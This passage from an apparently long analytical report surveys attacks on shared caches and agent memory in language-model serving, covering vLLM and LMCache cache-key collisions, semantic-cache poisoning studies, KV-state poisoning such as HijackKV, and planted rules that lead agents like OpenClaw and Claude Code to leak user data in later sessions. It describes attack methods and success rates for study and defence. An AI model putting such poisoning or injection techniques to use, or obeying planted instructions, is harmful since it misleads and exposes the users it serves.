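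### Predictable keys in vLLM's prefix cache

In February 2025, the vLLM project disclosed its prefix-cache flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-25183. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of the advisory, *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025). It explains that vLLM hashed blocks of tokens with Python's built-in function and started each chain of blocks from the hash of Python's empty value, `None`. Before Python 3.12, that hash usually changed whenever the program restarted. Python 3.12 made it constant, so someone who knew a prompt in use could prepare a different prompt with the same hash in advance.

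The project rated the severity as low. It estimated that a cache of 50,000 messages averaging 300 tokens each would produce an accidental collision about once in a trillion requests. This estimate does not measure the risk from an attacker who deliberately searches for collisions.

vLLM repaired the flaw in stages. Version 0.7.2 replaced the constant with a random value chosen at each start. Version 0.8.3 offered SHA-256, but operators had to turn it on, which vLLM advised for services with several tenants. Speed was the main concern. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on the project's forum, the developer who proposed the change measured 3.6 milliseconds instead of 0.8 for hashing 50,000 tokens. SHA-256 became the default only in version 0.11.

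Operators can still choose xxHash, a faster but weaker option, though vLLM warns that collisions could leak private information between tenants. The code documentation for vLLM 0.9.0 shows that the starting value is random only if the operator hasn't set a seed. Multiple servers need a common seed to compute the same keys, and Wu and colleagues advise keeping it secret. Secrecy matters mainly with a non-cryptographic hash, since SHA-256 resists collisions even when everyone knows the starting value.

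### Two image shapes with one key

CVE-2025-46722, which the vLLM project published in May 2025, concerns the missing image data. OSV's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, gives the example of a 30×100 image and a 100×30 image. Both contain 3,000 pixels. If a program writes out the pixels row by row without marking where each row ends, and the pixel values come in the same order, the two images produce identical sequences even though they look different.

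vLLM computed its key from this sequence alone and left out the width, height and colour mode, so the two pictures got the same key. It also left out the palette that some image formats use. In those formats, each pixel is a number that refers to a list of colours, and the same numbers with a different list make a different picture.

The danger comes from images that somebody has made to collide like this. Two ordinary photographs would almost never collide, because thousands of pixel values would have to match. Two blank white images of 30×100 and 100×30 pixels would collide, but mistaking one for the other seldom matters.

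The advisory lists versions 0.7.0 to 0.8.5.post1 as affected and 0.9.0 as the first fixed version. Wu and colleagues report using version 0.6.4 in their experiments, including one on images, so the defect may be older than the advisory indicates. They write that the patched vLLM converts every image to one format, with red, green, blue and transparency values for each pixel, and includes the image's width and height in the data it hashes. It also includes the dimensions of videos and tensors.

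### LMCache's 16-bit image key

LMCache is an add-on for vLLM that moves KV states out of GPU memory so that more of them remain available for reuse. Its first design left images out of the cache key. vLLM marks an image's place in the token sequence with placeholder tokens, which are the same for every image. As LMCache (2025) explained that July, two requests with the same text but different images therefore matched, and one user's request could receive KV states from an image that someone else had uploaded.

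Version 0.3.1 fixed this by replacing the placeholders with a number derived from the image's hash. But the fix introduced a new defect, because LMCache kept only two bytes of the 16-byte hash that vLLM supplied.

In May 2026, a user reported the short key to VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database. According to the report, VulDB's *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning*, 16 bits allow only 65,536 values. Two particular images have a 1 in 65,536 chance of sharing a value, but a busy cache holds many images, and any pair could collide. Among 300 images there are 44,850 pairs, which gives about an even chance of at least one collision. When the reporter ran the key function on randomly generated image identifiers, the first collision came after about 260 of them on average.

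LMCache could therefore confuse two ordinary pictures without any attacker, but only if they share the same 16-bit value and the surrounding tokens also match. The tokens would often match in a service that asks the same question about every uploaded picture. They would match less often in a chat assistant, because people write different things before they attach a picture. The reporter's published test covers only the key function and doesn't run a model, so it doesn't show an answer about the wrong picture.

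The flaw took several months to fix. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2026-10813 Detail* (2026), shows that a proposed fix was still awaiting acceptance in early June 2026. By 28 October, OSV's *LMCache KV Cache utils.py hex_hash_to_int16 weak hash* (2026) listed version 0.5.5 as the fixed release. It also quotes an LMCache contributor who traced the function to version 0.3.1 and found it still present in 0.5.4.

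The reporter had suggested a key of at least 64 bits. At 64 bits, it would take about five billion images to reach a 50% chance of an accidental collision. Deliberate collisions would still be possible, since Wu and colleagues produced one at 64 bits in SGLang.

### Why the severity ratings differ

Security organisations rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a scale called CVSS, based on assumptions about who could carry out an attack, how difficult it would be and what harm it could do. CIRCL's *fkie_cve-2025-46722* (2025) includes two different ratings of the vLLM image flaw, one from GitHub, where the project published its advisory, and one from NVD. VulDB and the person who reported the LMCache flaw disagreed even more about its rating.

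| Assumption | vLLM image key: GitHub | vLLM image key: NVD | LMCache: reporter | LMCache: VulDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network | Local access |
| Difficulty | High | Low | Low | High |
| Access rights needed | Low | None | None | Low |
| Harm to the correctness of data | None | Low | High | Low |
| Score | 4.2 (medium) | 7.3 (high) | 7.4 (high) | 3.6, or 1.1 (low) on the newest version of the scale |

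The two vLLM scores differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how difficult the attack is and what access rights it requires. Both sets of assumptions are defensible. According to Wu and colleagues, making the colliding images takes almost no resources, but the attacker also has to get an entry into a cache that the target uses, which is much harder on some services than on others.

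GitHub's assumption that the flaw doesn't harm the correctness of data is harder to accept, because the advisory itself warns of incorrect cache hits and abnormal responses. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* has the same inconsistency. It describes a flaw that lets an attacker poison the cache, yet it also gives a score of 4.2 and records no effect on correctness.

The main dispute about the LMCache flaw is whether an attacker can reach it remotely. The reporter assumes that anyone who can send pictures to a service could trigger it. VulDB classifies the attack as local and difficult, without giving a reason. NVD had not published its own score as of June 2026.

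The reporter's view fits better with how these servers work. The servers receive pictures in requests over a network and compute the key from them, and LMCache's own account of the earlier defect involved pictures from different users. A local rating would suit a copy that one person runs on a private computer. But to reach the high score, the reporter also assumed serious harm to the answers, which a test of the key function alone can't demonstrate.

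### Disclosure and repair

Wu and colleagues reported their findings to seven projects. Six of them, vLLM, SGLang, GPTCache, AIBrix, rtp-llm and LMDeploy, confirmed the vulnerabilities. The seventh, OpenPPL, isn't listed among those that responded. TGI isn't listed as a recipient, although the survey marks its prefix cache as open to collisions.

vLLM, AIBrix and GPTCache had completed repairs by the time the paper appeared. AIBrix added random numbers to its hash, as vLLM had first done. GCVE's *vLLM AIBrix Prefix Caching hash.go random values* (2025) lists version 0.2.0 as affected and 0.3.0 as repaired. Wu and colleagues received three CVE numbers but withheld them to keep the paper anonymous during review. The numbers probably belong to the AIBrix flaw and the two vLLM flaws, which match the defects in the paper.

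GPTCache doesn't match questions by hash, so it needed a different fix. Its developers accepted a patch from Wu and colleagues that lets an operator have a language model check each cache hit before the user receives the answer. The operator chooses the model and its instructions. The cache still finds entries by similarity, so the protection depends on how well the model judges them.

### From a defect to a web page

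There is no public evidence that anyone has used these flaws against a real service. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a note on exploitation to many CVE records. The note is "none" for both the vLLM prefix flaw, in MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (note dated February 2025), and the AIBrix flaw. For LMCache, CIRCL's *LMCache KV Cache utils.py hex_hash_to_int16 weak hash* (2026) shows that CISA knew of a published proof of concept. *CVE-2026-10813* (2026), a page by the security company OffSeq with data from 30 October, lists no reports of exploitation and gives a 0.07 per cent chance of an attack within 30 days.

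The lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety, because an incorrect cache hit is hard to notice. If a model describes the wrong picture, the user will probably assume it made an ordinary mistake. To find the cause, the operator would have to process the picture again without the cache and compare the results.

None of the vulnerability records describes a test that began with a web page, and Wu and colleagues didn't run one. A picture on a website could exploit the vLLM image flaw only under several conditions. The agent would have to give the model the picture itself, which a text-only tool such as Anthropic's web fetch tool doesn't do. The pixels would have to arrive unchanged, but an agent alters them if it takes a screenshot or shrinks the picture. Someone else would then have to submit the matching picture to the same server, which would have to be running an affected version and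 still hold the cache entry.

The LMCache flaw requires less preparation because unrelated pictures can collide by chance. But nobody chooses which picture replaces which in a chance collision, so the result is a random error rather than an answer an attacker wanted.

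## Experiments that poison caches through direct requests

In laboratory experiments, several research groups have put false answers into shared caches and then retrieved them with other users' questions. The attacker sends requests directly to the service, as any customer could. The experiments therefore test whether a cache stores and reuses false answers, but not whether an attacker could publish content on the web that an agent would find and read.

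This matters especially for semantic caches, which use the question as the key. A customer chooses the question and can phrase it to get a false answer, so they can influence both the key and the cached answer. Someone who publishes a web page can usually influence only the answer, because the agent's user asks the question.

### False answers in GPTCache and three cloud services

Wu, Wang and colleagues tested GPTCache and the semantic caches that Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer in their clouds. They took questions with known answers from three public datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and MS-MARCO (real Bing searches). For a version of GPTCache that stores generated pictures, they used captions from the Flickr30k dataset.

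Each attempt started with a cache holding 1,000 other questions, drawn at random. The attacker picked a target question and sent a request that resembled it but led the model to give a wrong answer. The researchers then asked the target question. For text, they counted a success if a language model judged that the reply meant the same as the attacker's answer, while for pictures, people judged the result. They made 500 attempts in each configuration.

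Attacks on GPTCache succeeded 88 per cent of the time for text and 81 per cent for pictures. These figures average the results of white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the internals of the cache's embedding model, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker doesn't. The cloud attacks were all black-box and succeeded 82 per cent of the time on AWS (Amazon), 89 per cent on Azure (Microsoft) and 87 per cent on Alibaba, although the detailed AWS results average closer to 81 per cent.

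Requests containing an injected instruction worked best on every text service, with success rates of 87 to 98 per cent. Requests without one, which instead steered the model towards the wrong answer or supplied invented background information, still succeeded in 76 to 92 per cent of attempts. A filter that checks only for injected instructions would therefore miss many of these attacks.

A poisoned entry was also returned for other wordings of the target question. Wu, Wang and colleagues had a language model rephrase each of 20 target questions in 20 ways. In GPTCache, 95.7 per cent of the rephrased questions received the false answer after a black-box attack, compared with 70.0 per cent after a white-box attack. The white-box attacker had fitted the request so closely to the target's exact wording that it matched fewer of the rephrased questions.

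The researchers ran the cloud tests on applications they had set up themselves, so no other customers received false answers. The results apply to applications that a company might build with these caches, and they don't show that Amazon's or Microsoft's own assistants are vulnerable. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised to add a warning to its documentation, while Amazon and Microsoft were still investigating when the paper appeared. Microsoft's developer documentation now warns, on the page *llm semantic cache store policy*, that matching by similarity can return incorrect, outdated or unsafe answers. *LaCache* (2026), which proposes a defence, is one of the later papers that use the attack as a test case.

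### Competing questions

An attacker can poison a semantic cache only with a request that misses it. Suppose someone has already asked when the museum closes on Thursdays, and the cache has stored the correct answer, five o'clock. If the attacker sends a similar question, the cache returns that answer and stores nothing new. Even if the attacker gets an entry in, Ben's question may resemble the correct entry more closely.

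Wu, Wang and colleagues measured this effect by filling the cache with questions that resembled the target more or less closely. The attack's success rate fell as the resemblance increased. Raising the number of cached questions from none to 5,000 hardly changed the rate. A full cache therefore offers little protection unless it holds questions close to the target.

This means the success rates in the main test probably describe attacks on less common questions better than attacks on trending ones. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker would choose breaking news or another trending topic, because one false answer could then mislead many people. But a cache is also most likely to hold a correct answer to a question many people are asking. The 1,000 other questions in the main test were a random sample from very large datasets, so few of them would have competed with the target.

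### How long a false answer stays

To study what it takes to keep a false answer in GPTCache, Wu, Wang and colleagues simulated 500 users who together sent about two requests per second. If every request missed the cache and created an entry, all 1,000 entries that the cache holds by default would be replaced in about nine minutes. Requests that hit an existing entry slow this down because they add nothing.

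In the simulation, an attacker had to renew the false entry less often when the cache was larger and more often when there were more users. Wu, Wang and colleagues accept that a poisoned answer may not last on a very busy service, but argue that it could still do harm because even occasional hits would add up.

For the cloud services, they assumed that entries expire after ten seconds. They describe this as Alibaba's default and also applied it to AWS and Azure, which had no default of their own. But Alibaba's documentation gives a default expiry time of 0, which means that entries never expire. This default appears in Higress' *AI 缓存*, the manual page for the cache in Alibaba's gateway software, and in English in Alibaba Cloud's *ai cache*.

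A misreading seems more likely than a change in the default since the experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues quote the expiry time as 10,000 milliseconds. Higress uses that number for how long the gateway waits for a reply from the cache's database or embedding service, and it gives the expiry time in seconds.

If entries never expire, Ben could receive the wrong museum hours days after Ana asked, instead of only within ten seconds. But a correct answer would last just as long and could keep a false one out. In the cloud tests, the researchers got past competing entries by waiting for them to expire. That wouldn't work on a cache that keeps everything, so their success rates for the three clouds may not apply to Alibaba's documented default. Their estimate that keeping a false answer on Alibaba's service for a day would cost about 90 US cents also assumes the ten-second limit.

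Microsoft requires operators to set an expiry time for cached answers and supplies no default. Traefik's gateway keeps each caller's cached answers separate by default, according to its *Semantic Cache* documentation. Apache APISIX's *ai cache* documentation describes a cache that matches only identical requests unless the operator turns on semantic matching.

### A customer-service assistant

Wu, Ying and colleagues studied one kind of question in more detail by simulating a customer-service assistant that used GPTCache with a similarity threshold of 0.8. The attacker wanted the assistant to promote a competitor when customers asked how to cancel a subscription.

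The researchers set aside 100 questions about cancelling from a public collection of customer-service messages to represent the victims. A language model wrote similar questions for the attacker, who added text meant to produce the misleading answer. The researchers then put a chosen number of these attack questions into the cache and counted how many of the 100 victim questions hit one of them. The hit rate averaged 66 per cent and peaked at 72 per cent, with more than 500 poisoned entries in the cache. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 75 per cent, which the detailed results don't explain.

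In each run, the cache held only the attacker's questions or only genuine ones, so the 66 per cent hit rate was measured without competition from genuine questions. Customers generally hit the cache more often in the runs with genuine questions. In a real cache containing both, many customers would probably have matched a genuine question instead of the attacker's.

In the customer-service experiment, the poisoned hit rate dropped sharply once the threshold rose above 0.75. In the tests by Wu, Wang and colleagues, success stayed about the same until the threshold passed 0.95. One likely reason is that their attacker knew the exact question the victim would ask, while the customer-service attacker had to anticipate 100 different ways of asking. The two groups also used different embedding models.

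### Adding retrieved documents to the question

Wu, Ying and colleagues also tested an assistant that adds retrieved passages to each question before the semantic cache computes its embedding. The assistant searched 799 genuine customer-service dialogues for the three most relevant to each question and placed them before the question, along with a fixed introductory phrase.

The average similarity between customers' questions and the attacker's rose from about 0.77 to 0.83, which would turn the average pair from a miss into a hit at a threshold of 0.8. Wu, Ying and colleagues suspect that the texts became more alike because they now began the same way. If two questions about cancelling retrieve the same three dialogues, most of the text is identical, so the differences between the questions affect the embedding less.

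However, the test used a threshold of 0.6, which the average pair exceeded even without the dialogues, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the added text and how much from the lower threshold. The attacker needed 100 questions to match the success that had taken 500 in the first test.

The retrieved dialogues also made the attack slightly less effective. With them, 92 per cent of the answers returned from the cache were poisoned, but Wu, Ying and colleagues don't give the earlier, higher figure. They think the genuine dialogues sometimes led the model to answer the attacker's question correctly, so the cache stored a harmless answer. Every document in the collection was genuine, so the attacker influenced the system only through questions.

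### Wrong matches in vLLM

Wu, Ying and colleagues also exploited the faulty cache keys they had found in older versions of vLLM. Their prepared text collisions hit the prefix cache every time. Each took about half an hour to compute and cost roughly five US cents. In one test, a program that checks code for security problems overlooked a malicious component because vLLM reused the KV states of harmless code. Another test used the published instructions for xAI's Grok assistant on a different model on the researchers' own server, so Grok itself wasn't attacked. In the image test, a moderation system received one picture but reused the stored result for another, so it missed content that it had detected without the cache.

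These tests confirm that the defects, which vLLM's developers have since fixed, could change a model's answers.

### An automated search for colliding questions

A computer search can find a question that matches another more reliably than a person can write one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a program called CacheAttack that adds text to a malicious request until the cache treats it as equivalent to a chosen harmless question. The attacker doesn't know the cache's embedding model, so they either do most of the search on a publicly available substitute or test each candidate on the real service, which takes much longer.

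For the main test, they drew 50 harmless questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and had GPT-5.2 write 4,185 malicious instructions. They call these indirect prompt injections, but the attacker sends them directly to the service, not through a web page or document. They measured the hit rate, which was the share of harmless questions that retrieved a planted entry, and the injection success rate, which was the share whose answer then followed the malicious instruction.

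| Cache | Method | Hit rate | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | Testing on the real service | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| GPTCache | Searching on a substitute | 83.1% | 77.1% |
| KV cache that matches similar questions | Testing on the real service | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| KV cache that matches similar questions | Searching on a substitute | 80.4% | 77.0% |
| AWS | Testing on the real service | 80.6% | Not reported |
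| Azure | Testing on the real service | 88.3% | Not reported |

A simpler search method had a hit rate of only 36.2 per cent in GPTCache. The two outcomes differ because the model sometimes refused the malicious instruction, and the cache then stored a harmless reply. The figures come from only 50 questions, so a different sample could change them by several percentage points.

The attack worked less well when the substitute differed from the cache's real embedding model. The hit rate was 92 to 94 per cent when the two models were the same and 50 to 87 per cent when they differed. Among differing models, it was highest when their designs and training were similar. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret would therefore help somewhat, but an attacker who guesses a related model could still succeed often.

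Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested an agent whose cache stores tool calls and their results. When a request hits the cache, the agent skips both the model's reasoning and running the tool. Under attack, the share of tasks in which the agent chose the right tool fell from 93.2 to 8.7 per cent, and the share with correct final answers fell from 87.0 to 3.2 per cent. The paper defines the figures under attack in contradictory ways, and they are interpreted here in the way that fits the reported hit rate of 90.6 per cent.

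In a separate demonstration, a user asked a simulated trading assistant about market news, and the cache returned an earlier response that included an order to sell 5,000 shares. This illustrates that a wrong cache hit can cause an agent to act, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. A single staged example doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

### KV states that carry an earlier user's text

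HijackKV, an attack that Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, poisons stored KV states without making the system confuse two questions. It works only on systems that reuse a passage's KV states at any position in a request and share them between users. The attacker submits a passage that other people are likely to use, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions, with optimised text in front of it. Because a passage's KV states depend on the text before it, the stored states partly reflect the attacker's text. A later user who includes the same passage can then get the attacker's answer, although their request contains nothing malicious.

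The researchers tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each on four kinds of questions, two of them medical. They drew 200 questions from each dataset and had a language model choose a wrong answer to each question. In the main test, the attacker had a copy of the model, and poisoned KV states covered 30 per cent of the text supplied with the victim's question.

The paper reports an average success rate of 94 per cent in a single attempt, which matches the average share of answers that changed in any way. In about 90 per cent of cases, the model gave the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted. Without a copy of the target model, the attacker still changed 62 to 97 per cent of answers but got the intended answer in only 9 to 46 per cent of cases.

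The amount of poisoned text also affected how often the attack succeeded. When it made up only 10 per cent of the supplied text, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer in 53 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on whether and how it recomputed part of the cache. The influence weakened over a long conversation, but after about 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the attack still produced the chosen answer in 47 per cent of cases on average.

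The optimised text succeeded every time in this test, while a plain instruction succeeded in 17.5 per cent of cases and a longer passage of plain misinformation in 23.5 per cent. Random text never worked. An ordinary misleading paragraph might therefore sometimes affect the KV states of the passage after it, but far less reliably than optimised text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't test whether such a paragraph would have the same effect if an agent read it on a website.

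The main tests assume that the cache doesn't already hold the passage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a popular passage is more likely to appear in a victim's request but is probably already cached from someone else's request, while a rare passage is easier to poison but seldom reused. They consider moderately shared material, such as internal documents and code files, the most practical target. Frequently used passages would also be harder to replace in caches that remove the least recently used entries.

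They ran all the tests offline on their own computers. They recommend a further study with recorded traffic to measure how often a poisoned passage gets into the cache and stays there long enough for someone to reuse it.

### Stored reasoning

Some newer systems save a model's past reasoning to help with later questions. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack on a system that stores a response and its KV states but discards the reasoning before it. The attacker holds an ordinary conversation in which the model first produces misleading reasoning and then a harmless-looking response. The response's KV states still reflect the misleading reasoning after the system discards it.

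The attacker needs no access to the model's internals. Zhu, Jung and Szyller tested three openly available models on science questions and programming tasks. The attack succeeded in up to 79 per cent of cases when the victim asked exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. For other questions on the same topic, it succeeded in 16 to 46 per cent. A program that checks responses for injected instructions flagged 1 per cent of the poisoned ones.

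The KV states aren't the only possible cause of the wrong answers, because the saved response also contains the answer the attacker wants. In HijackKV, by contrast, the shared passage itself is harmless. Zhu and colleagues compared the two attacks directly with limited computing resources, and the new attack did better in eight of nine settings. They gave HijackKV a smaller search budget than its developers had used, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger with full resources.

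### Unrequested logos in generated pictures

*Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Sun, Jie and Liu, 2025) examines a cache for image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. An approximate cache stores some of the unfinished pictures. If a new prompt is similar enough to an earlier one, the model starts from the earlier unfinished picture and skips up to half of the steps. Whatever is already visible at that stage, such as a company's logo, can remain in the new user's picture.

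The researchers built their own version of NIRVANA, a cache designed at Adobe, and ran it with two image models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. The attacker first sent many requests to work out what kinds of prompts the cache held, then planted similar prompts that included a logo, using 50 poisoned prompts for each of six logos.

Sun, Jie and Liu then replayed one million real prompts in the order people had originally sent them. Unlike the other experiments, this one measures how many requests an attack would reach. With FLUX, 3,646 prompts hit a poisoned entry, and 2,104 of the resulting pictures showed a logo. With Stable Diffusion 3, 4,931 prompts hit a poisoned entry, but only 1,360 pictures showed a visible logo, because the model often failed to draw the logos clearly.

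A hit produced a visible logo 58 per cent of the time with FLUX and 28 per cent with Stable Diffusion 3. The FLUX logos appeared for at most about 0.2 per cent of all prompts, though on a large service that could still affect many people.

The replay also shows that the rules for removing old entries can both help and hinder an attacker. In a separate test with 14 million prompts, unusual entries stayed in the cache for up to 44 hours. They lasted longest under NIRVANA's rule, which keeps the entries that save the most computation and get the most use. They disappeared soonest when the cache removed the least recently used entries first, because ordinary users' prompts rarely matched them.

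For the logo attack, however, NIRVANA's rule led to fewer poisoned hits than the simpler rules. It kept popular genuine entries in the cache, where they continued to match users' prompts in place of the poisoned ones. A smaller cache led to more poisoned hits because the genuine entries left it sooner.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The experiments measure different outcomes under different assumptions. The researchers ran them on software they had set up themselves, except in the CacheAttack and cloud tests, where they used commercial cache services in their own applications.

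| Study | Cache | Attacker's access | Sharing | Model | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Semantic | Requests; in some tests also the embedding model | Users of one application | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus; Stable Diffusion 3.5 for pictures | Target question gets the attacker's answer |
| Wu, Ying and colleagues, customer service | Semantic | Requests | Users of one application | Qwen2.5-7B for the attacker's questions | Customer's question hits a poisoned entry |
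| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Semantic; also KV states for similar questions | Requests and a substitute embedding model | Users of one application | Qwen3-8B | Harmless question hits a planted entry |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | KV states reused at any position | Requests and a copy of the model, or of a different one | All users of the server | Llama, Ministral and Qwen, mostly 8B | Answer changes, or becomes the attacker's choice |
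| Zhu and colleagues | KV states of stored reasoning | Requests | All users of the reasoning store | Gemma, Qwen and GLM, 7B to 9B | Model gives the attacker's answer or writes the faulty code |
| Sun and colleagues | Unfinished pictures | Requests | All users of the image service | FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 | Number of hits and visible logos |

HijackKV's 94 per cent and the customer-service attack's 66 per cent measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that HijackKV is more dangerous. The 94 per cent assumes that the poisoned KV states are already in the cache and that the victim's request reuses them. The 66 per cent accounts for customers' questions that don't match any poisoned entry. An attack that almost always succeeds after a cache hit may still affect few people if hits are rare.

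Two very different percentages can describe the same result. Suppose one in 400 users of the travel assistant asks when the museum closes on Thursdays, and 88 per cent of those users receive a false answer. The success rate is 88 per cent for that question but only 0.22 per cent across all users. The lower figure is close to the share of prompts that produced a logo with FLUX, although the two attacks and caches have little else in common.

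## Experiments that start from published documents and images

An attacker who can only publish content is weaker than one who sends requests directly, because they can't see the reply or adjust the next attempt. During 2026, several research groups tested this weaker kind of attack by planting content in documents, web pages or pictures and checking whether it still affected an agent after the agent had finished reading it. It often did, but the stored state always belonged to one user or one conversation, so none of these experiments shows published content changing another person's answer.

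### Planted rules in an agent's notes

Most of this work concerns persistent memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes four ways outside content gets there. The agent may save something in response to an instruction, or keep notes because its standing instructions require it. The system may also condense a long conversation, or turn past experience into a procedure for later tasks. When the agent later retrieves the content, it treats that content as trusted knowledge.

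*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, September 2026) tested whether OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, save instructions that they find in a document. The attacker prepares a document that contains harmless material and a request to remember a rule for future work, such as inviting an outside account to every new calendar event. The attacker never contacts the agent. A user later gives the agent the document and asks an ordinary question about it.

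The researchers took 30 questions from four public collections and paired each one with each of four rules that leaked private information through email, calendars, shared documents or forms. They saved each of the 120 combinations as plain text, an image and a PDF, for 360 samples. Each agent ran with three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max. None is from Anthropic, so the Claude Code results don't show how Claude models would behave.

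OpenClaw wrote the planted rule into its memory in 73.7 per cent of trials and Claude Code in 66.9 per cent. The researchers then opened a new session and asked for a routine task in a simulated workspace, such as creating a calendar event. OpenClaw followed the malicious rule in 55.5 per cent of these trials and Claude Code in 81.7 per cent.

Claude Code's later-session figure of 81.7 per cent can't be a share of all the documents, because the agent saved the rule from only 66.9 per cent of them. The later trials evidently started with the rule already in memory. If every saved rule was equally likely to work, a document had about a 55 per cent chance (0.669 × 0.817) of causing a leak in Claude Code and a 41 per cent chance in OpenClaw.

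The results behind these averages varied widely. In later sessions, OpenClaw with Qwen3-Max followed the rule in 30.8 per cent of trials, while Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 92.5 per cent. Calendar rules worked most often, at 87.8 per cent on OpenClaw and 96.7 per cent on Claude Code. Email rules worked in 37.8 per cent of trials on OpenClaw and 76.7 per cent on Claude Code.

The agents also answered the user's original question correctly in 81 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the agent and model. A user who got a correct answer would have little reason to check the agent's notes.

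In this experiment, the user gives the assistant the document, so the assistant doesn't have to search for a web page, and the memory belongs to that user. If Ana gave her assistant a museum brochure with a planted rule, the assistant would save the rule in her notes. The rule could then make it leak her plans, or those of people she invites to an event, but another user's assistant would not read the rule.

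### Text, PDFs and images

Huang and colleagues put the same words into all three formats, so their results show how much the format matters.

| Outcome | Agent | Plain text | PDF | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the rule | Claude Code | 91.4% | 61.9% | 47.5% |
| Agent saved the rule | OpenClaw | 99.4% | 67.2% | 54.5% |
| Agent leaked information in the same session | Claude Code | 42.2% | 32.2% | 21.7% |
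| Agent leaked information in the same session | OpenClaw | 88.9% | 49.5% | 44.7% |

Plain text worked best and images worst on both agents. The later-session results aren't broken down by format, so they don't show whether a rule saved from an image works as well as one saved from text.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how the content reaches the model. Plain text can go directly into the agent's task, while an image or PDF usually requires a tool call and an extra step to extract the content. The agent is then more likely to mark the content as untrusted. They didn't test this explanation separately. Trouble reading the images is a less likely cause, because Claude Code answered more of the harmless questions correctly with images (88.1 per cent) than with plain text (81.1 per cent).

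A second experiment gives this explanation some support. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared instructions in images with instructions in text, using Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The agent had to rank three options on a simulated web page. In one version, a picture on the page contained an instruction to remember to put the lowest-scoring option first in future. In another, the agent received the same words as text, in the same surrounding format. The researchers ran 240 cases of each version, then removed the page and gave the agent a new ranking task in a fresh session.

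The agent saved the instruction in 52.5 per cent of cases with the picture and 60.0 per cent with text. It later followed the instruction in 40.0 per cent of all cases with the picture and 42.5 per cent of all cases with text. After a harmless picture, it made the attacker's choice in only 2.5 per cent of cases.

Wang and colleagues presented the picture and the text in the same way, and the gap in saving between them was 7.5 percentage points. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the gap between plain text and images was about 45 points. This fits the idea that the route matters more than the format, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

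The route also affects how these results apply to browsing. An agent that opens a web page normally receives its text through a tool, so the 91 and 99 per cent rates for plain text may be too high for pages it finds itself. The rates for PDFs and images, between 48 and 67 per cent, are probably a better guide. The 60 per cent that Wang and colleagues measured for text falls within that range.

### From saving a rule to acting on it

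An agent can save a planted instruction and never act on it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through five memory systems, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. They added the text once to the result of a tool call, as if the agent had read it in a document or message. The agent then continued with ordinary tasks in the same field, such as banking or travel. The researchers ran 93 task sequences for each memory system.

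| Memory system | Saved some form of the text | Retrieved it, share of later tasks | Acted on it, share of later tasks | Acted on it at least once, share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

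Four of the systems saved the text almost every time, but the agent acted on it in at most about a fifth of later tasks. Much of the variation comes from how each system processes its notes. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from a session, and this step may have removed some of the planted text. Graphiti kept the full text in one case the researchers inspected, but its search returned only short statements about how things were related, which didn't include the instruction.

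When Yang and colleagues tailored the planted text to each memory system, the agent acted on it more often, in 9 to 46 per cent of later tasks. Knowing which memory system an agent uses therefore helps an attacker, but someone publishing a page for unknown readers often won't have this information.

The planted text also spread within memory, because an agent that retrieved it could write a new note repeating it. With untailored text, between 18 and 40 per cent of successful retrievals included at least one of these copies, depending on the system. Deleting the original note would therefore not always remove the instruction.

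Wang and colleagues found much higher rates in their main experiment. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and planted instructions in files such as emails, spreadsheets and web pages. The agents saved the instruction in 75 to 92 per cent of cases and later followed 59 to 76 per cent of the instructions they had saved. But the user's task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the researchers sent a follow-up message if the agent didn't save it the first time. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent rejects an improper rule when its user has asked it to adopt rules from the material, rather than how often it would save such a rule during ordinary reading.

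The same experiment shows that the effect can be hard to notice. In 56 per cent of cases where the agent had saved the instruction, it used the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour. For example, an expense summary could contain every required item but name the wrong account.

### How long the influence lasts

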